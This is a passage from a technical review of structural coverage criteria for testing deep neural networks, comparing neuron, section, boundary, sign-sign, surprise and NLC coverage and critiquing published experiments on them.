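Scaling can also reverse the order of a neuron's activations. On test 2, X has an activation of 3 and is the most active neuron, so its scaled value is 1. On test 3, its activation doubles to 6, but W reaches 9, so X's scaled value drops to 0.67. With a threshold of 0.75, X counts as active at 3 and inactive at 6. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) raise this objection to neuron coverage in *DeepGauge*. They also object to using one threshold for all neurons, since Z may never reach a value that is ordinary for W.

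Neuron coverage saturates quickly at a threshold of 0. Sekhon and Fleming report in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* that two inputs gave 100% neuron coverage on LeNet-1, the smallest network in the LeNet family. They used DeepXplore's code and continued to find failures after coverage reached 100%. Scaling makes quick saturation likely because every neuron above the lowest value in its layer has a scaled activation greater than 0. Two inputs can therefore cover a whole layer if different neurons are lowest on each.

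The same paper reports an average coverage of 30.5% for ten random inputs on three LeNet networks, also with a threshold of 0. This is hard to reconcile with the saturation result. Pei and colleagues obtained the same average for these networks with a threshold of 0.75, so the stated threshold of 0 may be a mistake.

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured the neuron coverage of LeNet-1 on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. Coverage was 100% with a threshold of 0, 62% with 0.2, 31% with 0.5 and 24% with 0.75. On another MNIST network, even a test suite containing only one kind of digit reached 100% with a threshold of 0.

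A higher threshold delays saturation, but no value is obviously right, and the choice can change which network appears better tested. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, compared networks on the standard test sets for their tasks. At a threshold of 0.3, a 54-layer ResNet reached 99.95% coverage and LeNet-5 reached 83%. At 0.9, the ResNet reached only 20% and LeNet-5 reached 64%.

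Testers also have to decide what counts as a neuron. LeNet-1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image and produces maps of outputs. A single layer can output thousands of numbers, but Pei and colleagues list only 52 neurons for the whole network, so they must count each map as one neuron. Usman and colleagues' scores are multiples of 1/42, which implies that they count 42 neurons. Pei and colleagues report 57.7% coverage of LeNet-1 on the full test set with a threshold of 0.75, more than twice the 24% above. The two groups trained their networks separately, so the counting rules may explain only part of the difference.

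### Sections and boundaries of the training range

Ma and colleagues replace the shared threshold with separate limits for each neuron. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. They call the values between these limits the major function region and the values outside them the corner-case region. A full distribution of each neuron's activations would describe normal behaviour better, but they consider it too computationally intensive for large networks.

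Their k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = (sections that contain an activation from at least one test) ÷ (k × number of neurons).

With k = 4, each section of W's range is 2.5 wide, and the activations 6, 2 and 9 fall into three of the four sections. The tests reach two sections for X, two for Y and one for Z, so the score is 8 of 16 sections, or 50%. X's activation of 6 and Y's activation of 1 don't count because they lie outside those neurons' training ranges.

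Two other criteria count such values:

boundary coverage = (neurons that exceed their highest training value + neurons that fall below their lowest) ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

strong-activation coverage = (neurons that exceed their highest training value) ÷ (number of neurons).

X exceeds its range on test 3 and Y falls below its range on test 2, so boundary coverage is 2/8, or 25%. Strong-activation coverage is 1/4, also 25%. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 5/8, or 62.5%, because W, X and Z have a lowest training value of 0 and a ReLU neuron cannot go below that. Ma and colleagues usually found higher strong-activation coverage than boundary coverage, and they suggest ReLU as the reason.

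The same name can refer to different calculations. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts a neuron under k-multisection coverage only if the tests reach all of its sections. By that definition, the small layer scores 0% instead of 50%. The survey also omits the lower limit from boundary coverage, which makes boundary coverage the same as strong-activation coverage.

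### The most active neurons in each layer

Ma and colleagues also define top-k neuron coverage, which uses only the ranking of neurons within a layer:

top-k neuron coverage = (neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test) ÷ (all neurons).

Top-k coverage is based on the expectation that the most active neurons indicate a layer's main function. In the example, W is the most active neuron on tests 1 and 3, and X is the most active on test 2, so top-1 coverage is 50%. Y is second on test 1, so top-2 coverage is 75%. Ranking needs no threshold or training range, but a neuron with a small range, like Z, may never rank high enough to be covered.

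A top-k pattern consists of the k most active neurons in every layer, regardless of their order within the layer. The score is the number of different patterns the test suite produces. For k = 2, the example has two patterns: W and Y on test 1, and W and X on the other tests.

By this definition, top-k coverage cannot fall as k increases. Yet Usman and colleagues report 89% for LeNet-1 with k = 10 and 1% with k = 1,000, and Li and colleagues also report scores that fall as k increases. For k ≥ 15, the LeNet-1 scores in the 2025 study equal 10 ÷ k, so the software apparently divides by a number that grows with k. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking the code as well as the name of the criterion.

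### Scores that follow the number of tests

Suppose a network has 100 neurons and a tester divides each neuron's range into 1,000 sections, giving 100,000 items to cover. One test produces one activation per neuron, so it can cover at most 100 items, or 0.1%. Full coverage needs at least 1,000 tests, and 1,000 are enough only if no two tests reach the same section of any neuron. If activations were random and evenly spread over the range, 1,000 tests would cover about 63% of the sections, and reaching every section of just one neuron would take about 7,500 tests on average.

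The counts from Usman and colleagues fit this arithmetic. With 1,000 sections per neuron, a suite of 1,000 tests reached each section about once on average, and a suite of 800 tests 0.8 times. The average for 800 tests was the same whether the images showed one kind of digit or all ten. Coverage can still differ between such suites, because one suite's activations may be more concentrated in a few sections.

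The number of test inputs affects comparisons between networks. Ma and colleagues tested LeNet networks on 10,000 digit images, but used only 5,000 images for ResNet-50, a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs. With 10,000 sections per neuron, 5,000 images can cover at most 50% of the sections, while 10,000 images could cover all of them. ResNet-50 scored 22.8% and LeNet-4 scored 39.7%. If activations fell uniformly at random across the sections, the expected coverage would be about 39% for the smaller suite and 63% for the larger one. The two networks reach similar fractions of those figures.

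Ranking individual tests by k-multisection coverage is also unhelpful. *DeepGini* (2019) notes that almost all single tests have the same score. In the example, test 1 is the most ordinary test but ranks first because it covers four sections. Tests 2 and 3 cover only three each because each has one activation outside the training range.

Strong-activation coverage depends on suite size for another reason. MNIST has 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. If both come from the same distribution, each neuron's highest activation over all 70,000 digits has a one in seven chance of occurring on a test digit. The expected score from chance alone is therefore about 14%, and it would rise to about 25% for a suite of 20,000 new digits. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% for LeNet-4 and 14.9% for LeNet-5, but 38.5% for LeNet-1.

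The number of top-k patterns can nearly equal the number of images. On ResNet-50, 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns for k = 1, 2 and 3. The network has 176 layers, and even two possible top-k sets per layer would allow far more patterns than there are images in any test suite.

### The case for finer sections and boundary values

Ma and colleagues argue that failures can occur both within and beyond the range of values seen in training. Sections show whether the tests exercise the full range, while boundary values show where the network is operating beyond it. To test the criteria, they added adversarial examples to the original test images. The table gives results for two methods of making them, JSMA and BIM.

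| Score | LeNet-4, 10,000 digits | With 10,000 JSMA images added | ResNet-50, 5,000 images | With 5,000 BIM images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-section coverage | 70.4% | 77.7% | 43.0% | 47.8% |
| Boundary coverage | 9.1% | 16.2% | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Strong-activation coverage | 13.5% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 66.2% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,395 | 4,999 | 9,998 |

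Ma and colleagues tested neuron coverage with thresholds from 0 to 0.75 and found that it barely changed when they added the adversarial images. They conclude that their criteria capture differences in behaviour that neuron coverage misses.

However, the enlarged suites contain twice as many images, and the experiment does not compare them with suites enlarged by the same number of ordinary images. This weakens the digit results most. Across four methods and the two larger LeNet networks, only one of the eight enlarged suites exceeded the 25% strong-activation coverage expected from 20,000 fresh digits. The ImageNet results are stronger evidence because adding the BIM images nearly tripled strong-activation coverage on ResNet-50, while doubling a suite with more images of the same kind should at most double its expected score.

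Usman and colleagues kept the test set at 1,000 digits and replaced up to 100 of them with adversarial images. Boundary, strong-activation and k-multisection coverage rose, while neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, 0.2 or 0.75 stayed about the same. The same three measures also rose when the replacement images contained a small white square, which the network had learned from poisoned training data to classify as a 7. These results support the claim that extreme activations can reveal unusual behaviour.

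These results don't show that the criteria respond to failure itself, because the substituted images also look different from ordinary digits. In language models, Ren and colleagues found that failing inputs produced only 0.32% more coverage than merely noisy ones.

A network can also fail without extreme activations. The Carlini/Wagner method makes smaller changes to an image. Adding 10,000 of its adversarial images left strong-activation coverage unchanged on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, so those images pushed no additional neuron above its training maximum. Ma and colleagues caution that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects.

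Boundary criteria also do not record how extreme an activation is. X would cover the same item with an activation of 6 as with one of 60. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) makes this objection to thresholds and ranges in general, and proposes measuring how far a test's activations are from those of the training data.

### Why an active neuron is not a tested function

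These criteria are most useful for finding gaps. If a ReLU neuron stays at zero on every test, the tests provide no evidence of what the network does when that neuron is active. If no test reaches the top quarter of a neuron's range, its effect at those values is also untested. Usman and colleagues describe a network with one neuron that no test covered, and note that developers might be able to remove it or that the test set might be inadequate. The coverage score alone does not show which explanation is right.

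A neuron may help detect several unrelated features, so covering it doesn't show that a test suite includes all of them. For example, if one neuron responds to both wheels and clock faces, a photograph of a clock covers it even if the suite contains no wheels. k-multisection coverage doesn't solve this problem, because clocks alone could produce activations throughout the neuron's range.

A network can also spread one function over many neurons. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible on/off patterns, and later layers may respond differently to each one. A single test that activates all ten gives them 100% neuron coverage but leaves the other 1,023 patterns untested.

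Pei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a neuron cannot always be matched to one object or property, but their main illustration assumes such matches. They imagine a network that distinguishes faces from cars, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and suggest that it might mistake a clown's red nose for a car. Random testing would probably miss this failure because red noses are rare. Tests with full neuron coverage could miss it too, because an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons.

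## Coverage of neuron combinations, paths and activation distributions

A network's output depends on how its neurons act together, which criteria for single neurons do not measure. Other structural criteria define their coverage items by relations between neurons: the effect of one neuron on another, the joint state of several neurons, or where a whole layer's activations for one input lie relative to those for other inputs. These criteria describe more of what a network computes, but most have far more items to cover, and some need too much computation for large networks.

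### An MC/DC criterion for neurons

MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a program can change a decision on its own. Sun and colleagues apply this idea to networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Each coverage item pairs one condition neuron with one decision neuron. A neuron's sign serves as its truth value, and is positive if the neuron's sum before the ReLU is zero or more and negative otherwise.

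Four coverage criteria each compare two tests and require the other neurons in the condition neuron's layer to have the same signs in both.

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Changes sign | Changes sign |
| Value-sign | Changes value but keeps its sign | Changes sign |
| Sign-value | Changes sign | Changes value but keeps its sign |
| Value-value | Changes value but keeps its sign | Changes value but keeps its sign |

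The tester decides how large a change in value has to be to count. Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's sum in their experiments to grow at least twofold for sign-value coverage and at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They set no minimum for the condition neuron. The score is the share of neuron pairs that at least one pair of tests covers.

The small network from the first section can illustrate this. Its first hidden layer has the sums A = 4p + q, B = −2q and C = q − p. After the ReLU, the next layer computes

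D = 2A − 7B + C, E = 3A + 6B − 5C, F = −A + 4B + 9C.

The table gives the sums before the ReLU for two tests.

| Input (p, q) | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 11 | 2 | −4 | 8 | 45 | −3 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |

In the first hidden layer, only A changes sign. In the next layer, D and F change sign, so the two tests achieve sign-sign coverage of the pairs A–D and A–F. E stays positive, but its sum is nearly four times as large on one test as on the other, so the tests also achieve sign-value coverage of A–E. B has the same value on both tests and C is inactive on both, so A alone must have caused these changes.

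Sign-sign coverage can count a pair of neurons as covered even when the first neuron's change would not have changed the second's sign by itself. Sun and colleagues illustrate coverage of the pair A and D with the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). Between the first input and the second, A switches off, B rises from 0 to 2, and D turns negative. Zero counts as positive, so B has not changed sign and the pair counts as covered. But B's rise lowers D by 14, while switching off A lowers it by only 0.8. If B had not changed, D would have fallen to zero and kept its sign. MC/DC doesn't have this problem in programs, because a condition that stays true has not changed at all.

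Sign-sign coverage is much harder to achieve than neuron coverage. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) give full neuron coverage, but A, B and C all change sign between them, so sign-sign coverage is 0%. Eight tests are enough to cover all nine pairs between the two hidden layers: (3, −1), (0, −1), (1, −1), (2, 1), (0.5, 1), (−16, −1), (−1, 1) and (−2, −1).

Sun and colleagues prove that neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage. If two tests cover a pair, its decision neuron changes sign between them, so it must be active on one of them. A suite that never activates a neuron therefore can't cover any pair in which that neuron is the decision, and a suite with full sign-sign coverage must also have full neuron coverage.

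Value-value coverage gives no such guarantee under the thresholds in their experiments. The small network has no biases, so multiplying an input by five multiplies every sum by five. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, 5) therefore cover all nine pairs, even though B and E are inactive on both.

### Generating tests for neuron pairs

Two ordinary test images rarely differ in the sign of just one neuron in a layer, so Sun and colleagues generate pairs that do. Fixing which neurons are active turns a ReLU network into a set of linear equations. A linear-programming solver can then look for the smallest change to an image that flips the chosen signs without changing the others.

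The experiments used ten fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, each with at least 97% accuracy, and measured how many of the generated test pairs were adversarial examples.

| Criterion | Coverage across the ten networks | Adversarial share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
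| Value-value | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

Sun and colleagues see the adversarial examples as evidence that the criteria are useful. However, the solver searches for the smallest change that satisfies the criterion, and an example counts as adversarial only if the change is small. A comparison with equally small changes that ignore coverage would show how much the criteria contribute.

The problem is greater for larger networks, for which *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the solver with a search that follows the network's gradients. The search starts from the output of the fast gradient sign method, which is a way to make adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an average of 84% of the tests generated this way were adversarial. The starting point may account for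 much of that figure.

The number of pairs also grows quickly. Of the ten MNIST networks, the one with the fewest neurons has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, and 2,860 pairs between them. To reduce the number, Sun and colleagues tried keeping only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights for each decision neuron, and found similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples. For VGG16, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, they treated groups of neurons as single conditions and sampled 2,000 pairs. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the tests were adversarial, depending on the maximum group size.

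In their 2019 paper, Sun and colleagues also tested whether sign-sign coverage reflects variety in the inputs. They started with all the MNIST test images of the digit 0 and added the other digits one at a time. Neuron coverage exceeded 90% with zeros alone, as did a version of k-multisection coverage with two sections per neuron. Sign-sign coverage rose roughly in line with the number of digits and reached at most about 30%.

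They conclude that sign-sign coverage is a good proxy for how many of the network's functions a suite exercises. But the suite grew from about 1,000 images to 10,000 as they added digits, so the number of possible test pairs rose from about half a million to 50 million. More pairs give more chances to isolate one neuron, whatever the images show. Comparing suites of equal size with different numbers of digits would separate the effect of suite size from the effect of adding digits.

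Another experiment compared a convolutional network with 14,208 hidden neurons to one with 1,536. About 1.6% of the tests were adversarial for the larger network and about 7% for the smaller one, but sign-sign coverage was at least 99.7% for both and so did not reflect this difference.

### Combinations of neurons within a layer

DeepCT applies t-way coverage to the neurons in a layer. Each neuron is a factor with two values, on and off, and the items to cover are all the on/off combinations of every group of t neurons in the layer.

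Neurons A, B and C form three pairs with four states each, so 2-way coverage has 12 items. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) cover six of them, or 50%. DeepCT can also count only the groups in which the tests have reached every state, which gives these two inputs a score of zero.

If testers could choose each neuron's state freely, four tests would be enough to cover all 12 items. Because A, B and C are never all active, any four tests that cover every item must include the input (0, 0), which leaves all three off. A suite without that input needs six tests. Each of the 12 items is feasible, but the pairs are harder to cover because one combination of all three neurons is infeasible.

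Nobody can find such constraints by hand in a large layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 1.3 billion 3-way items. One test covers an eighth of them, because it puts each group of three neurons in one of its eight states. The first few tests therefore raise the score quickly, and the items left uncovered may be rare or infeasible.

### Paths and causal relations

DeepPath's items are chains of neurons, one from each of several consecutive layers, together with their on/off states. Four layers of 100 neurons contain 100 million chains, which give 1.6 billion items if all 16 on/off combinations for each chain count. Some items are almost impossible to reach. For example, B and D in the small network are both off only at (0, 0), because only B has a negative weight on D.

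A tester can reduce the number of chains by keeping only those that matter to a decision. Neuron path coverage finds them with relevance propagation, which divides an output among the neurons in the previous layer in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back towards the input. The neurons with the largest shares form the critical decision path.

For example, F has the value 8 for both inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1). On the first input, C contributes 9 and A contributes −1, while on the second, B contributes all 8. If the network's decision depended on F, the critical paths would run through C on the first input and B on the second. Neuron coverage records only that F was active on both inputs.

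*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) explains how neuron path coverage turns these paths into a score. The method measures distances between paths, divides the distances into intervals, and counts the intervals that are covered. This keeps the number of items to cover manageable, but a covered interval no longer identifies a particular path. The method also needs the network's weights and gradients, and its propagation step works only for models that assign labels or values to inputs, so Yuan and colleagues left the method out of their experiments.

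As Kim and colleagues describe it, causality-aware coverage uses statistical independence tests on the data to find causal relations between neurons, and a suite scores higher if it reveals more of them. Unlike sign-sign coverage, it doesn't require a pair of test inputs that isolates one neuron. However, two neurons can vary together because both respond to the same feature of the input, so the independence tests must rule out such common causes. There are also many pairs to consider, about 353 million for the 26,570 neurons in the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-50 that Yuan and colleagues used.

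### Clusters of activations

Another approach treats all the activations in a layer as one point in a space with a dimension for each neuron. In TensorFuzz, a tool that generates tests, a test starts a new cluster if its point is farther than a chosen threshold from every point already recorded. The coverage score is the number of clusters.

Counting clusters of activations can detect new combinations even when each neuron stays within its usual range. But the threshold for starting a new cluster has to suit the network. Yuan and colleagues used thresholds of 10 to 50 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and made them 100 times larger for ImageNet, where a threshold of 10 would have put every image in its own cluster. Sun and colleagues point out that the number of clusters also has no known maximum.

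The count can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose a single neuron has the activations 0, 6 and 12 on three tests, and the threshold is 7. In that order, 0 starts a cluster, 6 joins it, and 12 starts another because it is more than 7 away from 0. If 6 comes first, 0 and 12 are both within 7 of it, so there is only one cluster.

### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage reduces a test's position to one number, its distance from the training data in activation space. Its inventors call this number surprise adequacy, and there are three main ways to calculate it:

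- The likelihood version estimates how densely the training data's activations surround those of the test and takes the negative logarithm of that density.
- The distance-ratio version finds the nearest training input in the class that the network predicts for the test. It divides the distance to that input by the distance from that input to the nearest one in another class.
- The Mahalanobis version measures the distance from the training data's average activations, scaled by how much the activations normally vary in each direction.

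Surprise has no natural maximum, so the tester chooses an upper bound U and divides the range from 0 to U into equal intervals, or buckets:

surprise coverage = (buckets that contain at least one test) ÷ (all buckets).

Tests with a surprise above U do not count toward coverage. Suppose there are ten buckets, suite P has surprise values of 0.25, 0.55, 0.95, 1.35 and 2.65, and suite Q has values of 0.45, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5.

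| Upper bound U | Suite P | Suite Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 30% | 50% |
| 30 | 10% | 30% |

If U is low, most of Q's tests lie beyond the last bucket, and if it is high, P's tests fall into the first few. The choice of U therefore determines which suite appears more thorough. A high U may also create buckets that no realistic input can reach. Yuan and colleagues found U and the number of buckets hard to tune separately, so they fixed the width of a bucket instead and reported how many buckets the tests reached. This removes the need for U, but the count no longer has a maximum.

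Surprise coverage counts as structural because its items depend on the network. The same image can fall into different buckets for two networks trained on the same data, so calculating the score requires the network as well as the images.

If no test has a surprise value between 4 and 5, the tester learns how unusual the missing inputs are but not what they look like. Tests can also miss kinds of input within a covered bucket, because two inputs can be equally far from the training data in opposite directions.

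Computing time and storage are also constraints. The distance-ratio version compares each test with all the training data, and Yuan and colleagues needed more than 12 hours to assess one ImageNet suite with it. Criteria that need little computation per update took a few minutes. The Mahalanobis version can store a table for each class of how every pair of neurons varies together. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 27,560 neurons and 1,000 classes, these tables would take about three terabytes at four bytes per number. Testers can avoid much of this computation and storage by measuring surprise in only one layer.

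### NeuraL Coverage and its eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues argue that a layer, not a neuron, is the smallest meaningful unit of computation, and that a criterion should describe the distribution of its outputs. They set eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It describes a neuron's continuous output precisely, instead of dividing it into states such as on and off.
2. It takes account of correlations between neurons.
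3. It analyses how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It responds to the density of that distribution, so that rare outputs count.
5. It can use knowledge from the training data.
6. It works through matrix operations, which graphics processors perform quickly.
7. Updating it for a new test is cheap.
8. It has no settings for the tester to choose.

The first four describe what a criterion should measure, while the others are mainly practical. Yuan and colleagues found that testing tools spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage, and they made existing criteria more than 100 times faster to compute by rewriting them as matrix operations.

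Their own criterion, NeuraL Coverage or NLC, is based on the covariance matrix of each layer. The matrix has a row and a column for every neuron. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance, which measures how widely its activations spread across the tests. The other entries are covariances, which measure how far two neurons rise and fall together. For a layer of m neurons,

layer score = (sum of the absolute values of all entries) ÷ m².

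NLC is the sum of the layer scores. Yuan and colleagues say that it meets all eight requirements and that no earlier criterion does.

For example, suppose two tests produce the activations (1, 1) and (3, 3) in a layer of two neurons. Both variances and the covariance are 1, so all four entries in the matrix are 1 and the score is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. If the tester adds (1, 3) and (3, 1), the suite contains all four combinations of high and low activations. The variances are still 1, but the covariance is now 0 and the score falls to 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The suite with more combinations scores lower because correlation between neurons raises the score.

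Yuan and colleagues compared NLC with earlier criteria by constructing suites whose order they thought was clear. They took 100 test images and made many copies with random noise, on the assumption that these copies were less diverse than the original test set. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, given as increases over the coverage of the training data:

| Criterion | Test set, 10,000 images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
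|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| 100-section coverage | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| Clusters, threshold 10 | 55 | 60 | 44 |
| Likelihood surprise, bucket width 10 | 44 | 69 | 83 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC ranked the test set first, followed by the larger set of copies. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older criteria respond more to the number of inputs, or to how much the inputs differ from the training data, than to their diversity.

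Yuan and colleagues then assumed that adversarial examples should score higher than the test set because they reveal more failures. On the same network, NLC was 1.0 for the test set, 2.4 for examples made with the Carlini/Wagner method and 22.9 for those made with projected gradient descent. Several older criteria also ranked the suites this way. To check whether the scores rose only because the images had been altered, they altered 1,000 test images with the same methods but kept the network's predictions unchanged. NLC fell to 0.13 and 0.20, well below the test set's 1.0. Boundary coverage and strong-activation coverage failed this check on all three networks they tried.

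The criteria were also used to guide a test generator. On CIFAR-10, using NLC produced 8,716 failures among 10,000 generated images, compared with 4,730 for random changes. On ImageNet, the figures were 9,975 and 6,448.

### The critique of NLC

Kim and colleagues presented a critical review of NLC at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped invent surprise coverage, which ranks poorly in the NLC experiments. However, readers can check the review's main objections from the NLC formula.

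NLC does not meet the requirements that Kim and colleagues set for a coverage score. It has no maximum, and adding tests can lower it. Yuan and colleagues prevent such drops by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of order by shuffling each test set 20 times and comparing the highest score with the lowest.

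| Network | Largest drop, CIFAR-10 | Largest drop, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

A difference of 10% wouldn't reverse most of the rankings above, where scores often differ by a factor of two or more. But it matters to a developer checking whether a small change made a test suite better or worse. Kim and colleagues report that no earlier criterion has the same flaw, although the number of clusters in TensorFuzz can also depend on order.

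They also object that adding up the entries of the covariance matrix discards much of its information. They give two matrices for three neurons. In one, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third, while in the other only the first and third vary together. The entries add up to 16 in both matrices, so NLC is the same for both.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume that the activations occupy. It is 56 for one matrix and 48 for the other. In the two-neuron example above, it rises from 0 to 1 when the suite gains the missing combinations, while NLC falls. However, the determinant is zero unless there are more tests than neurons in the layer and every neuron's activation varies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it takes more computation and does not solve NLC's fundamental problems.

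NLC also gives very unequal weight to different layers. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total. In these classifiers the last layer produces the class scores, so NLC mostly measures how widely the outputs vary. This might explain why PGD examples score so highly, since PGD can push a network towards extreme scores for a wrong class. Reporting each layer separately would avoid the problem, but one test suite could then score higher on some layers and another suite on others.

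Kim and colleagues also dispute the ranking of test suites that Yuan and colleagues assumed. A high failure rate doesn't imply high coverage, because a suite made only of unusual inputs can reveal many failures and still cover little of a network's normal behaviour. Diversity depends on how one measures it, because images that look alike to a person can produce very different activations.

They support this with counterexamples on CIFAR-10. To compare how well test sets detect faults, they used the tool DeepCrime to create 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberate faults. The ordinary test set detected 44 mutants, and altered images that kept their original predictions detected 46, a small difference. They describe altering the original test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered only a tenth of it, so the comparison does not exactly test the order that Yuan and colleagues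 assumed.

The diversity experiment used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the activations of noisy copies differed from those of the full test set. The divergence was 0.00006 for copies of 100 random images and 0.0114, about 190 times as much, for copies of 100 similar images. This suggests that copies of a random sample can preserve most of the full set's activation pattern. But the measure compares average histograms, so a suite with few distinct images can score well if its overall activation distribution matches the full set's.

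These experiments weaken the evidence that NLC ranks test suites correctly, but they don't show that another criterion ranks them better. Kim and colleagues describe the test-generation experiment as properly designed. They consider the eight requirements valuable, although avoiding both divisions and settings made it hard for NLC to have a clear maximum. For future comparisons, they recommend using a series of test suites, each containing all the tests in the previous one, and faults that developers made or a tool inserted.

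### Attention layers and large language models

Most of these criteria assume that an input produces one activation per neuron. Language models process text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron produces an activation for every token. Yuan and colleagues treated every step of a recurrent network as a separate layer, which gave the network 129 layers. If testers did the same for a large language model, the number of items to cover would depend on the length of the prompt. They can instead use only the last token's activation, average the activations over all tokens, or count a neuron as covered if any token activates it. With the third option, long prompts tend to score higher than short ones.

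Testers must also choose what to measure in attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The attention weights determine how much each token contributes, and they are always positive for the tokens a model can use, so neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 would be complete after one prompt. Testers can avoid this by treating each number in the layer's output vector as a neuron. Single-neuron criteria, clusters and NLC then work as before.

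Sign-sign coverage adapts poorly to language models. Yuan and colleagues left it out even for image networks such as ResNet-50, because there were too many neurons to compute it and because it supports only ReLU. Many language models use other activation functions, which let some negative values through, so a negative sign doesn't mean that a neuron is off. It is also unrealistic to expect two tests to differ in the sign of exactly one neuron in a layer. If each sign in a layer of 4,096 neurons were an independent coin toss, the chance of this would be 2⁻⁴⁰⁸⁴.

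Criteria that keep a few numbers per neuron are still practical for such models, unlike those that Ren and colleagues ruled out for having too many items. NLC falls between the two. Its covariance matrix for a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes. The output layer is a bigger problem because it has one score for every token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, its matrix would have ten billion entries and take up 40 gigabytes. A tester could leave that layer out, but in the image classifiers the last layer accounted for nearly all of the NLC score.

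## Whether structural coverage tracks the quality of tests

Testers who judge a suite by its structural coverage usually assume that a higher score means better tests. Stated exactly, this hypothesis compares two suites with the same number of tests on the same network:

if suite 1 has a higher coverage score than suite 2, then suite 1 tends to reveal more failures, or more faults.

The suites must be equal in size because a larger one usually scores higher and reveals more failures, even if the criterion measures nothing useful. Even if the hypothesis is false, structural coverage could still reflect how diverse the tests are, and it could still help a program generate tests that fail.

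### Why coverage might reveal failures

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) attributes the success of structural coverage in ordinary software to two properties. Inputs that run the same part of a program are homogeneous, meaning either all of them cause an error or none do, so testers can skip duplicates. High coverage also makes the inputs diverse, so the tests reach rarely used parts of the program that may contain undetected errors.

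One test per covered element is enough only if the inputs that cover it all pass or all fail. Programs meet this condition only approximately, and neural networks have no obvious equivalent of a branch that would group inputs this way. Suppose 200 inputs in a pool put a neuron into the same section of its range, and the network misclassifies ten of them. One input chosen at random covers the section but has only a 5% chance of revealing a failure, and the other 199 add nothing to the section's coverage. Adversarial examples make the problem worse, because a misclassified image can look almost identical to one that the network classifies correctly.

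### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues examined the related assumption that a network is more robust if its tests reach higher coverage. A robust network keeps its prediction when an input changes slightly. The researchers trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each one with three methods. They then retrained each classifier three times, adding the adversarial examples from a different attack each time, for a total of 100 networks including the originals.

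Dong and colleagues compared eight coverage criteria with two measures of robustness. The CLEVER score estimates how much an input can change before the prediction might change. The Lipschitz constant limits how strongly any change in the input can affect the output. They used Kendall's rank correlation for the comparison, which is the share of network pairs that coverage and robustness rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

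Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER score, an estimate of a network's robustness, with coefficients from −0.16 to −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage was more robust in about 35% of pairs. No other criterion correlated significantly with robustness on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, strong-activation coverage had a weak positive correlation with the CLEVER score, while k-multisection coverage, top-k neuron coverage and the likelihood version of surprise had negative correlations.

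These results don't test the main hypothesis. Every network trained on the same data set ran the same test suite, so the differences in coverage come from the networks, not the tests. If one network scores 60% and another 40% on the same images, those scores don't show which of two test suites would reveal more failures in either network.

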